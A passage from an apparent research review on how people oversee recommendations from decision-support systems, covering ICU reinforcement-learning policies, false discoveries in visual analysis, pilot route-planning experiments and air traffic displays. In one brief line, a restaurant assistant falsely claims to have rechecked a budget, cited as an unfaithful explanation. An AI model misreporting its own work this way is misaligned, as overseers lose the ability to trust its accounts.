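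Parbhoo and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees an impossible blood-pressure curve in a simulation could rightly ignore the recommendation that came with it. This would catch crude errors, but a plausible curve is only weak evidence that the recommendation is sound. The researchers did not test whether doctors spot bad curves.

Clinicians can also inspect the whole policy before anyone uses it. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients with low blood pressure differently. They reduced 102,844 time points to 19 such situations, or "decision regions", and let the system recommend treatments only there. The choices were fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. Clinicians could see the typical patient in each region, what tended to happen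 after each treatment, and what the system would recommend under three rewards.

The restriction greatly improved coverage. The effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice, and the estimates favoured the learned policies. Inspection still found doubtful advice. For patients with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may do badly whatever doctors try, but misleading records had led to the same kind of advice in the earlier sepsis work. In two other regions, the policies recommended fluids as well as vasopressors, although the patients had already had high doses and doctors might hold back.

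This shows that a person can find problems that a favourable score hides. It was not a controlled test, so it doesn't show how many problems clinicians would miss. The method also gets its coverage by leaving out anything doctors rarely did, so it can't be used to search for new options.

Expert judgement could fill some of the gaps. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds annotations estimating how actions nobody took would have turned out. With ideal annotations in a sepsis simulator, the effective sample size was 994 for data sets of 1,000 simulated patients. Real annotators would be less reliable, and an expert who makes the same mistake as the system would put that mistake back into the estimate.

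The easiest remedy is probably to show how many past cases each answer is based on. "Five of 5,000 past cases followed this plan" is easier to interpret than an effective sample size, and it would warn the overseer before they anchored on the estimate. It would not reveal a hidden confounder. None of these medical studies tested whether such a warning improves an overseer's decisions.

### False patterns

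An overseer who makes many comparisons can also find patterns that aren't real. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false pattern, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

Picking out the best or worst of a tool's what-if answers can mislead whenever those answers contain random noise. An operator who compares failure rates across 20 groups of turbines may find one group that looks alarming by chance. Similarly, if 20 simulated policies all have a true cost of 2 units and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the lowest estimate will be about 1.44 on average. More rollouts would shrink this gap, but they can't remove errors in the data behind the simulator. If the answers share a model, they are not independent, and a single error may make many of them wrong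 together.

Experiments on visual data analysis suggest that people don't allow for this very well. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people artificial data whose true patterns the researchers knew. More than 60 per cent of the insights participants reported were false. The 28 participants were moderately experienced analysts, according to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021).

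The task probably contributed to that high figure. Participants could report anything they thought reliable, and lost nothing by being wrong. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this task with an experiment by Battle and Heer, in which people answered specific questions about data and made errors at most 25 per cent of the time. An overseer with a specific question, such as whether a gearbox will last until the crew's next visit, may be closer to the people in Battle and Heer's experiment.

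Sarma and colleagues added penalties and tested whether showing uncertainty helps. Their 180 participants used results from 20 of the 200 stores in each sales region to judge which regions were profitable on average. They gained 50 points for each region they correctly called profitable and lost 150 for each one they wrongly called profitable. They saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once. Some participants saw a dot for each sampled store, some saw an average with an interval around it, and some saw a curve of plausible averages.

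People who saw intervals or curves wrongly marked about 10 to 15 per cent of all charts as profitable. Separate statistical tests with no correction for the number of charts would have wrongly marked about 20 per cent, and a standard correction would have cut that to 1 to 4 per cent. People who saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected tests. So showing uncertainty helped a good deal, but participants did not become more cautious as the number of charts grew.

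### Searching for a favoured answer

Confirmation bias adds to the problem of false patterns. An operator who wants to repair the gearbox could rerun a noisy simulation, stop at the first result that favours repair, and remember only that one, without meaning to mislead anyone. Early findings can also steer later searches. In a small study for *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), users tended to treat even slight differences between charts as insights, and mostly chose where to look next based on what they had already concluded.

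Asking people to record a judgement first may help. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023), 80 people used scatterplots to work out how pairs of quantities, such as phone screen time and sleep, were related. Half first drew the trend they expected. The people who did so reached the right conclusion 54 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for the others. Of the relationships they claimed to have found, 47.2 per cent were false, compared with 53.5 per cent for the others.

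That is a useful gain for very little effort, but the study's design made it more likely. The researchers chose true relationships that matched what a separate group of people already believed, so participants' expectations usually pointed in the right direction. The hardest cases in oversight are often those where the overseer's first judgement is wrong, and writing that judgement down could then anchor them to it more strongly.

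A follow-up experiment by Koonchanok and colleagues comes closest to testing a remedy for biased search. They either highlighted evidence against the participant's stated belief or showed how uncertain the sample was. Neither made a significant difference beyond that of recording the belief. But participants judged charts they were given and could not choose which data to examine, so the experiment did not measure biased search itself. It is still unclear how often overseers use what-if tools to justify an answer they already prefer.

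Preset tests would leave less room for this. Before anyone sees a recommendation, the organisation could decide that the tool will always double the failure probability, remove the most influential sensor and compare the advice with inspection. The overseer could still explore freely afterwards, with every probe recorded. Zgraggen and colleagues found that an analysis that counted all of a user's comparisons, including those that led nowhere, controlled false discoveries about as well as checking the insights on fresh data. According to Koonchanok and colleagues, however, that analysis required someone to review users' actions and eye movements by hand, and a tool can log probes much more easily than eye movements.

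A strict correction also makes real faults easier to miss. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20 comparisons near 5 per cent, each one must pass a threshold of 0.25 per cent. If an ordinary 5 per cent test would catch a real fault 80 per cent of the time, the stricter test would catch it only about 41 per cent of the time. When a missed fault would do far more harm than a needless check, an overseer may do better to accept some false alarms and test the most worrying patterns on new data.

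### Explanations that misdescribe the system

A what-if answer can be wrong about the world even when it describes the model correctly. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model itself, in which case researchers call it unfaithful. One example is the restaurant assistant that claimed to have rechecked the budget.

The sepsis system by Pei and colleagues has the same gap, despite its well-meant design. A separate language model writes the rationale after the system has fixed the dose. This model receives the patient's recent measurements and the chosen treatment, but not the predicted values used to choose between the candidates. It was trained to write rationales on another model's explanations of what clinicians had done. Fixing the dose first keeps a persuasive text from influencing it, and Pei and colleagues state that the rationale is not an account of how the system chose.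 But a doctor who reads that rising lactate supports more vasopressor could easily take it for one. The text also can't show that the predicted benefit depends on very few comparable patients.

Exploration can expose some unfaithful explanations. If the rationale cites lactate, the doctor can change the lactate value and see whether the recommended dose changes. If it doesn't, lactate probably wasn't decisive, although another measurement may have been enough to support the same dose. This test works only if the tool reruns the actual system. If it uses a faster approximation instead, as the wildfire researchers did during their search, its answers can be wrong about what the system would recommend as well as about what would happen in the world.

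Explanations can in turn expose a weak what-if answer. An example-based explanation that lists the past patients behind a prediction would show the doctor that there were only two of them, or that both were much less ill. Neither method would reveal something the records never contained, such as the noise of the grinding gearbox, which someone would have to go to the turbine to hear.

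## Did what-if planning tools protect pilots from bad recommendations?

Airline pilots often know things that a computer's data leave out, such as that summer thunderstorms over Texas can grow in ways no forecast predicted. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested whether pilots would use such knowledge to turn down a poor route when they had tools for trying out others.

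The thirty pilots who took part had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each spent about three hours with a planning program, half of it in training. The program showed the aircraft on a map with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. A pilot could lay out up to four routes, and the computer worked out the arrival time, fuel and best altitudes for each. The pilots thought aloud as they rerouted four flights around storms.

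The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

- With sketching only, pilots drew a route by clicking on the navigation points it should pass through.
- With constraints, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- With automatic suggestions, pilots had both of these tools, and each case opened with a route the computer had found under limits of no turbulence and no rain.

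All thirty pilots could therefore ask what-if questions. Drawing a route probes the policy, and changing the limits comes close to probing the reward, since it changes which routes count as acceptable. But pilots could not change the forecast, for example by moving a storm 50 miles east, so they could not probe the dynamics. The groups differed in whether and when the computer proposed a route. Every group had what-if tools and none received explanations, so the experiment shows whether such tools are enough to stop people accepting bad advice, but not whether they work better than explanations.

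### A route between two storms

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Storms lay scattered across the path, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb to only 33,000. The computer's automatic suggestion was to go east, between two severe storms that might merge, although going west made more sense. The computer treated the forecast as fact, and the forecast showed a clear gap. This is an example of brittleness, a system's tendency to give poor answers in situations its designers did not anticipate. The researchers had deliberately chosen a case that would bring it out.

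One of the ten sketchers took the eastern route, as did three pilots with constraints and four with automatic suggestions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, meaning four pilots against one. If the two designs were equally risky, a gap at least this large would occur about 30 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30), so the counts alone are weak evidence that the designs differed in risk.

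How the pilots reached their decisions is more informative. In the automatic group, nine of the ten pilots worked out more than one kind of route in detail, such as one to the east and one to the west, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. The automatic group also took the bad route most often, even though most of its pilots had looked at alternatives to the suggestion.

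Layton and colleagues attribute the result to how the pilots compared routes. One pilot compared the computer's suggested route with the original plan on time, fuel and turbulence before he looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, but dropped it when he saw that the forecast put moderate turbulence on its last third, and accepted the computer's route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one. Several others in his group also rejected their own alternative because of a single fault and took the suggestion by default. They showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the forecast for the eastern route was wrong.

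The display probably made this easier. The eastern route met the limits of no turbulence and no rain, so the screen showed a fault only in the western route. The eastern route's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and the screen didn't quantify that risk, no matter how many routes a pilot drew.

Sketchers seem to have thought more about the forecast because drawing a route made them look closely at the area near the storm. In the first case, a line of storms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all thirty pilots went around it to the north. Of the twenty who could get a route from the computer, eighteen took its suggestion, which passed close to the storm. Only two sketchers chose that path, and six gave the storm more room. To draw a northern route, sketchers had to pick the next leg at a point near the storm's edge. They zoomed in to do it, saw how close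 one of the legs came, and wondered whether the storm might move. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished line on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004). The computer's route was acceptable in that case, though, so the sketchers did not benefit from their caution. Layton and colleagues had not predicted the result. They admit that when they designed the case, they overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, as the pilots with suggestions did.

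Drawing a route leg by leg can also lead to a poor choice. Of the pilots who sketched a route, only one chose the eastern route to San Antonio. At each point he picked the next leg that looked clearest, and he never compared going east with going west. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better.

### What sketching cost

Working without the computer's suggestions had a drawback, which was clearest in the second case. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group.

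| | Sketching only | With constraints | With automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: went north, the efficient way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored several kinds of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: went north, as the computer advised | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass a storm on either side. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern routes ran into headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about 3 per cent more fuel and 8 more minutes. Three pilots in the group had never opened the wind map. In the third case, another pilot in the group flew east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

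Whether sketching is worth the extra fuel depends on how often the computer gives bad advice and how much harm that advice does. Suppose one suggestion in 100 is poor, and assume the rates from these small counts are accurate. On the other 99 flights, sketching wastes an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per cent of a flight's fuel. On the hundredth, it cuts the chance of a poor route from 0.4 to 0.1. Sketching is then worthwhile only if choosing a poor route is, on average, worse than wasting about four flights' worth of fuel. Most crews heading between two storms would presumably turn away in time, with little harm done, but a single accident would greatly raise the average.

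The fourth case had no right answer. Going north around a storm near Dallas saved about 2 per cent of the fuel and 3 minutes, but the storm was drifting that way, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass on the upwind side. A third of the pilots went south. Layton and colleagues take this as a reason to let people build and compare their own routes whatever the computer suggests, because competent pilots can weigh fuel against risk differently. This is probably the experiment's best argument for exploratory tools, and it holds even if the tools don't help pilots catch errors.

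To help pilots catch errors, Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer offer both the best northern route and the best southern route, so that pilots must look at the weather to choose. They also suggest an alert when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they warn that people may fixate on the options shown and miss a better one.

### Does it help to see the advice later?

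Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a report on the dispatchers, describes their experiment as identical to the earlier one with 30 pilots. The pilots in the 1997 paper therefore seem to be the same ones as in the earlier experiment, with the dispatchers added.

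The paper concluded that a recommendation shown early, while people are still working out the problem, affects how they judge the situation as well as how they compare solutions. A poor recommendation can therefore push them strongly towards a poor decision. The paper also attributes brittleness to designers failing to foresee a situation, deliberately simplifying the task to save money or time, misjudging how their system will behave, or making mistakes in building it. The usual safeguard against all four is to have a person make the final decision, but an early recommendation weakens it.

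If early advice is the problem, showing it later should help. *Weasel* (Hayes, Larson and Ravinder) reports that the 1997 study found the harm seemed smaller when people had explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer. The pilots' figures give this only slight support. Pilots who received a suggested route on request chose the poor route three times in ten, compared with four in ten for those who saw one at the start. The sketchers, who did best, never received a suggestion.

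Hayes and colleagues tested a what-if planning tool called Weasel on 18 members of the US Army and Air Force. Weasel lists the ways an enemy might position its forces, and users can switch assumptions about enemy behaviour on and off to see how the list changes. In one of three scenarios, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches. By the paper's fullest count, five participants made the same omission, and four of them had written their own list before they saw Weasel's.

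Two of the experiment's three procedures had people write their own list first, so that result is weaker evidence against delaying advice than it looks. If the researchers assigned the procedures evenly, about twelve participants wrote their own list first in the flawed scenario and six saw Weasel's list first. The rates would then be four out of twelve and one out of six, which show no benefit from writing first, but the numbers are too small to rule one out. Even in the flawed scenario, participants' lists were no worse on average with Weasel's help than without it. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a list with gaps may be a less dangerous error than a single risky route.

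### Support before the emergency

Three decades after the flight-planning experiment, another group of researchers, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), studied the same question with pilots and a different design in *Beyond Recommendations*. They distinguish two ways of reasoning with a computer's help. In forward reasoning, a person starts from the situation and works towards a decision. In backward reasoning, the person starts from the recommended answer and checks it against the facts. They expected recommendations to encourage backward reasoning, and help given throughout a flight to encourage forward reasoning.

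They tested this with 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers at German airlines. Each sat alone at a flight simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports, with their runways, weather, distance and so on. When something went wrong, the pilot had to choose where to land. Eight pilots used each version of the tablet:

- The baseline version showed only the table of facts, and only in an emergency.
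- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as best. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport failed, and pilots could edit the criteria and watch the ranking change.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports during normal flight, then adjusted the highlights to the emergency. It never recommended an airport.
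- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

(The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, but pilots would have found its rankings about as hard to trace as those of a neural network.)

In the last scenario, which matters most here, a power cut closes Hamburg airport an hour before landing, and the system recommends Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. The system had no data on traffic, so pilots had to think of this problem themselves. Zhang and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic.

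| Version | Chose Hanover (of 8) | Avoided it and cited traffic (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendation | 6 | 2 |
| Continuous | 4 | 3 |
| Combined | 3 | 5 |

Pilots did clearly worse with recommendations alone, where six chose Hanover, than with the plain table, where one did (one-sided p = 0.02, two-sided p ≈ 0.04). The other two versions did not differ significantly from the baseline, but that doesn't mean they were better than recommendations alone. Chance would often produce a gap of six against three (p ≈ 0.31), and a gap of six against four even more often. The last column also shows that two of the baseline pilots who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, without noticing the trap, which narrows the contrast a little.

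Continuous support misled some pilots even though it recommended nothing. It highlighted in red that the runways at Berlin and some other airports were slightly wet. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wetness as unimportant or didn't mention it. Many who saw the red agreed that the runways were fine but still found the colour hard to ignore, and one said this was partly why he had looked at Hanover.

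Pilots could edit the criteria in the recommendation version, so it also included a what-if tool. The tool could not have exposed the problem with Hanover, because traffic was not one of the criteria. Few pilots used it, and some who did were looking for support for a choice they had already made. They relaxed the criteria until their favourite airport ranked first, then treated this as confirmation, though the ranking only reflected their own opinion. One pilot could not get his favourite to rank first, and this made him reconsider.

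In another scenario, the pilots' agreement with the AI could easily have been mistaken for over-reliance if the study had not included a baseline group. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because four pilots consulted in advance had said they would rather stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer. These included seven of the eight pilots in the baseline group, who had no AI help.

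Forward reasoning did not slow pilots down. In that scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.073). Many had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while those with recommendations alone had to check it from scratch. The preparation was less useful when an engine failed, because the aircraft had moved on during the several minutes pilots spent dealing with the engine. It hardly helped with Hamburg, because pilots had prepared for a quick landing and did not need one.

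Zelun Tony Zhang, who led the study, concludes in a 2025 dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the decision. The results for the combined version are consistent with this but don't establish it. Pilots using that version saw the recommendation as soon as the emergency began, so the experiment tested preparing people for advice rather than delaying it. The experiment also used a single scenario with a hidden flaw, and the pilots worked alone, whereas a real cockpit has two.

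### What the pilots objected to

Eleven of the 32 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, while 17 liked them or asked for them. The critics mostly felt that recommendations took the decision away from them. One described the temptation to accept one as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Another, from the baseline group, expected recommendations to slow pilots down, because they would want to question the computer, decide independently and use all the information at once.

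A pilot in the continuous group compared the problem to a captain consulting a first officer. A captain who names a preferred airport and then asks for objections will probably hear none, so it is better to let the first officer speak first. Several pilots similarly wanted the tablet to show its recommendation only after they had made their own choice. Others suggested that pilots should set the criteria before seeing any ranking, and that the system should point out any criteria they had forgotten.

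All of them accepted the highlights in principle, despite the trouble with the wet runways. But 30 of the 32 pilots valued having all the facts in one table most, above either kind of AI help. The baseline version also provided this table. Pilots currently have to gather these facts from several sources, and one said a full comparison can take half an hour.

Only three pilots asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, which is the question a post hoc explanation answers. Seventeen wanted to know what the system's figures included, such as whether the time to an airport covered the approach or the fuel estimate allowed for the final reserve. Such questions could reveal a gap in the system's model, but someone still has to recognise that the gap matters. Zhang and colleagues had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, but six of the eight who had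 only its recommendations to guide them still chose Hanover.

Neither flight experiment compared people who had what-if tools with people who saw the same recommendation without them. A 2026 experiment did make this kind of comparison, by adding exploration to a recommendation. With the tools, four of Layton and colleagues' ten pilots flew between the storms, and more might have done so without them.

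## Does showing the whole range of options help people judge advice?

In Layton and colleagues' experiment, pilots who sketched their own routes learned only about the routes they thought of. A display can instead compute the options in advance and show them together, so the overseer can see how a recommendation compares with the alternatives without first suspecting a problem. Researchers have built two kinds of these displays. Those based on ecological interface design show the limits within which any action will work. Those from research on option awareness plot the outcomes of many simulated futures for each option.

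### Why, what and how

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design in the early 1990s to make industrial plants safer. An ecological display adds to the pipes, valves and instrument readings of a conventional plant diagram the constraints that relate those readings to one another, such as the laws of physics, so that operators can reason through problems that no written procedure covers.

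To find those constraints, designers draw up an abstraction hierarchy, a model of the work at five levels. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, describe the levels in general terms. For the wind turbine they might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Wind turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system should deliver | Cheap electricity, with nobody hurt |
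| Abstract function | The underlying laws | Wind energy becomes electricity, minus losses |
| Generalised function | Processes inside the system | Raising the blades' slow rotation to generator speed |
| Physical function | What groups of components do | The gearbox turns and its pump circulates oil |
| Physical form | The state, shape and place of each part | A worn tooth, a loose sensor |

The level a person is looking at shows what is there, the level above shows why it is there, and the level below shows how it works. For example, the gearbox turns to bring the rotation up to generator speed, and it can do so only while its teeth are sound. Designers call these connections means-ends links. The hierarchy leaves out who does the work and in what order, so the same model applies whether a person or a computer makes the decisions.

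The links matter for oversight because a bad reading can lead to a bad recommendation. An operator who can follow the links may trace the advice to keep the turbine running back to a loose sensor.

An ecological display also depends on sensors, and people might keep trusting it after a sensor fails. Borst and colleagues review several experiments on this, with mostly reassuring results. Reising and Sanderson found that operators diagnosed failures best when they had an ecological display rather than a conventional plant diagram and the plant had enough instruments. Burns found that people noticed sensor faults fastest when related information was spread out, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it was closely integrated. In most of this research, people controlled the plant by hand and had no automated advice to judge.

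### Drawing the safe headings and speeds

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft flying at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart. The solution space diagram shows the headings and speeds open to one aircraft, and marks those that would bring it too close to another. A computer builds it in four steps:

1. It takes the positions and velocities of the controlled aircraft, A, and a neighbour, B, and draws a circle of 5 nautical miles around B.
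2. It treats B as standing still, so that A moves at its velocity relative to B. Two lines from A that just touch the circle form a wedge. If A's relative velocity points inside the wedge, A will enter the circle.
3. It adds B's velocity to every velocity in the wedge. This moves the tip of the wedge to B's own velocity, and the wedge now covers A's actual headings and speeds.
4. It draws two rings for A's lowest and highest speeds and keeps the part of the wedge between them. It then does the same for every other aircraft. Any space still clear between the rings is safe, as long as the other aircraft hold their courses.

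If B is d nautical miles away, each edge of the wedge makes an angle of arcsin(5/d) with the line to B. The wedge is therefore 60 degrees wide for a neighbour 10 miles away and about 14 degrees wide for one 40 miles away.

Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots. Aircraft B is 20 miles north and 20 miles east of A, flying west at the same speed, so the two will meet in three minutes. B is 28.3 miles away, so the edges of the wedge are 10.2 degrees either side of the line to B. Each degree that A turns changes its direction of motion relative to B by only half a degree, so A has to turn more than 20 degrees left or right. If A can fly only between 350 and 450 knots, changing speed alone won't keep the two aircraft far enough apart.

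The controller sees a block of forbidden headings with safe ones on either side. Turning right takes A behind B, and turning left takes it in front of B. The diagram does not rank the safe choices, so the controller still has to weigh a wider margin against a shorter route.

Now suppose B's reported position is out of date and 7.5 miles behind its true position. The computer draws the wedge too far to the east, and A's present course falls just outside it. Seen from B, A approaches at 45 degrees to B's track, so the calculated miss distance is 7.5 × sin 45° = 5.3 miles. The diagram would show the two aircraft passing at just over the legal minimum distance even though they are about to collide.

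Field studies have found errors of up to this size in ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Radar measures positions separately, so B would still appear in the right place on the radar screen, and the wedge would point about 9 degrees away from it. A controller could notice the mismatch in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the wedges overlap and are harder to match to aircraft.

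### Supervising advice based on faulty positions

Borst and colleagues tested whether clearer links between the wedges and the aircraft help people catch this fault. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who already knew the diagram, but none was a professional controller. Eight had implicit links, so they had to work out which aircraft had caused a wedge from its shape and direction. The other eight had explicit links and could click on a wedge to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its wedge.

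Participants supervised about 11 aircraft at a time. Occasionally the computer advised a manoeuvre to avoid a conflict or send an aircraft towards its exit point. Participants had 30 seconds to rate the advice and accept or reject it. If they didn't decide in time, the computer carried it out. Each person completed four scored scenarios, with simple or complex traffic and with or without a fault. Three further scenarios contained no advice, so that faults would seem rarer. In each faulty scenario, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

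Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it identified the aircraft and described the error. The group with explicit links made significantly more correct diagnoses in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but not in simple traffic. Borst and colleagues had predicted a larger benefit in complex traffic, which makes the pattern more believable than if they had only noticed it afterwards.

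The evidence is thin. The reported test statistic corresponds to a gap of four people between the groups, most likely seven of eight versus three of eight. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small samples, gives p ≈ 0.12.

Better diagnosis also did little to improve decisions. Both groups accepted most of the correct advice but also much of the wrong advice. The group with explicit links rejected somewhat more of the wrong advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Only three people rejected nearly all of the wrong advice, and one of them had no explicit links.

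The other two had found a quick way to use the links, clicking the wedges nearest the advised course to see which aircraft lit up. Most of their group instead pointed at one aircraft after another. The researchers had deliberately not taught the quicker method, so training might have made the links more useful.

Some participants noticed a fault but misread it. They thought an aircraft was off to one side of its reported track, when it was further ahead. This made the advice look inefficient rather than unsafe, so they accepted it and adjusted it afterwards. They then had to make further corrections because the real error was still there.

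Both groups could see the diagram of the whole solution space, so the experiment tested only the links. It can't show whether people judge advice better with the diagram than without it. Participants could also detect the fault only because radar supplied a second set of positions. If the radar had contained the same error, the links would have led them to an aircraft shown in the wrong place.

Nobody received an explanation of the advice, either. In the example above, an explanation for advising A to hold its course might have given B's distance as 34 miles and its predicted clearance as 5.3 miles. A controller who compared this distance with the 28 miles shown on the radar could have found the fault without a diagram.

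### Taking over from the automation

As soon as a scenario began, ten of the 16 participants inspected the diagrams of all the aircraft and made their own plans, which the researchers had not expected. Participants could steer an aircraft only after accepting or rejecting the computer's advice about it, so these ten responded to the advice mainly to get control, often by accepting it and then steering as they liked. They did this whether or not there was a fault.

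This makes the accept and reject counts hard to interpret. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation and immediately replaces it isn't relying on it. Someone who accepts good advice and then discards it gets a perfect score for something close to under-reliance. Participants did rate the advice lower in the scenarios with a fault, so they had some sense of when it was worse, even though their decisions to accept or reject it hardly differed.

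This was arguably good oversight. The group with explicit links used more speed changes, perhaps because they could see solutions the computer had not offered. The researchers had also written the same advice for everyone in advance, so it may not have suited how some participants preferred to work.

The takeovers did not depend on whether the advice was wrong, which is evidence against the idea that showing the whole range of options helps people judge advice. An overseer who intervenes just as readily in both cases has changed their threshold for intervening without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The number of steering commands supports the same conclusion. Participants gave about 55 per cent more commands than the minimum when there was no fault and about 20 per cent more when there was one. The minimum was three times as high with a fault, so both percentages amount to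 nine or ten extra commands per group in each scenario.

When there was no fault, the advice was already safe, so the extra commands could at best have made the traffic more efficient. Some of them made it less orderly. Participants who wanted to move an aircraft that the simulator did not let them control sometimes steered another one into a distant aircraft's conflict zone, planning to resolve the conflict later. On balance, this looks more like under-reliance on the advice than better oversight. But the experiment did not measure lost separation or extra distance flown, which are needed to judge whether the participants' plans were better than the computer's. The simulator's odd rule about which aircraft participants could steer probably encouraged the behaviour too.

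Explicit links can't be the whole cause, since at least two of the ten did not have them. Borst and colleagues see a more general dilemma, because a display that shows every workable action helps people judge a recommendation but also gives them more reasons to prefer something else. If an organisation wants controllers to follow the computer's plan unless it is unsafe, such a display may make them less likely to do so.

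### A comparison with a plainer display

Testing whether showing the options helps requires a comparison group that can't see them. *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022) compared two ecological displays with a simplified version of the screens air traffic controllers use now. The ecological displays showed which headings and rates of climb would resolve each conflict, and how much time remained before it. The simplified version listed the conflicts without solutions, so users had to work out a solution or keep trying changes until the warning disappeared.

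Forty-five students with no knowledge of air traffic control each used one of the new displays and the plainer one. On ten questions about the traffic, the median number of errors fell from 5 to 1.5 with one new display and from 4 to 1 with the other. With the new displays, the students also answered much faster and took less time to resolve all the conflicts, and their reported workload did not differ. Twelve students tried to move on from the plainer display before resolving the least urgent conflict, but none of the twelve tried to skip a conflict with the new displays.

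The plainer display had some advantages on questions about how two aircraft were approaching each other, probably because it showed their relative positions and flight phase more directly. The analysis excluded seven students for being unusually slow, some of whom may have found the new displays confusing.

This is fairly good evidence that beginners solve problems better when they can see the solutions. It is weaker evidence that they judge advice better, because the computer never recommended anything. An overseer who can solve the problem quickly can compare a recommendation with their own solution, but the nursing students who followed a misleading prediction also had the patient's data to compare it with.

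### Many futures for each option

The solution space diagram shows which actions are possible. In other kinds of work, nearly every action is possible, and the difficulty is that nobody knows how each one will turn out. A dispatcher can send any number of fire engines to an explosion but may not know how large the fire is or how many engines will get through the traffic.

Jill Drury, Mark Pfaff and Gary L. Klein (not the Gary Klein who interviewed the fire officers) use the term "option awareness" for understanding how the available options compare. They distinguish it from situation awareness, or knowing what is going on. For example, someone with a complete picture of a fire can still send the wrong number of engines if they don't understand how the options compare.

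The method is a form of exploratory modelling. In *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, Drury, Klein and colleagues start with one option, such as sending three fire engines. A computer simulates it many times while varying what the dispatcher can't control, including the size of the fire, the share of engines that arrive and how long they take. It adds up the cost of each run, counting the engines, the damage, the casualties and the risk of being short of engines for the next emergency. It then does the same for the other options and plots the spread of costs for each.

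The dispatcher looks for a robust option, one with acceptable results in most plausible futures. In one example, people are stranded on a second-floor awning and the dispatcher can send up to five engines. Sending one engine has the lowest median, worst-case and best-case costs, so the choice is easy.

The choice is harder for the gearbox. With the earlier figures for repair, failure and inspection, 100 simulated months that matched the probabilities exactly would look like this:

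| Option | Costs in 100 simulated months | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | 90 months at 0, 10 at 20 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Inspect first | 90 months at 1, 8 at 5, 2 at 21 | 1.72 | 21 |
| Repair now | 100 months at 4 | 4.00 | 4 |

Running on and inspecting cost nearly the same on average, but the spread of outcomes shows ten failures from running on and two from inspecting. An operator who could not accept a single failure might sensibly choose the repair, even though it costs the most on average. Without making a single probe, the operator can see all this next to the advice to run on.

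Presenting information as counts of cases may itself help. Drury, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Sympathetic Decisions*, cite an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which doctors had to work out what a positive test result meant. The doctors were right more than four times as often when they received the information as counts rather than as probabilities.

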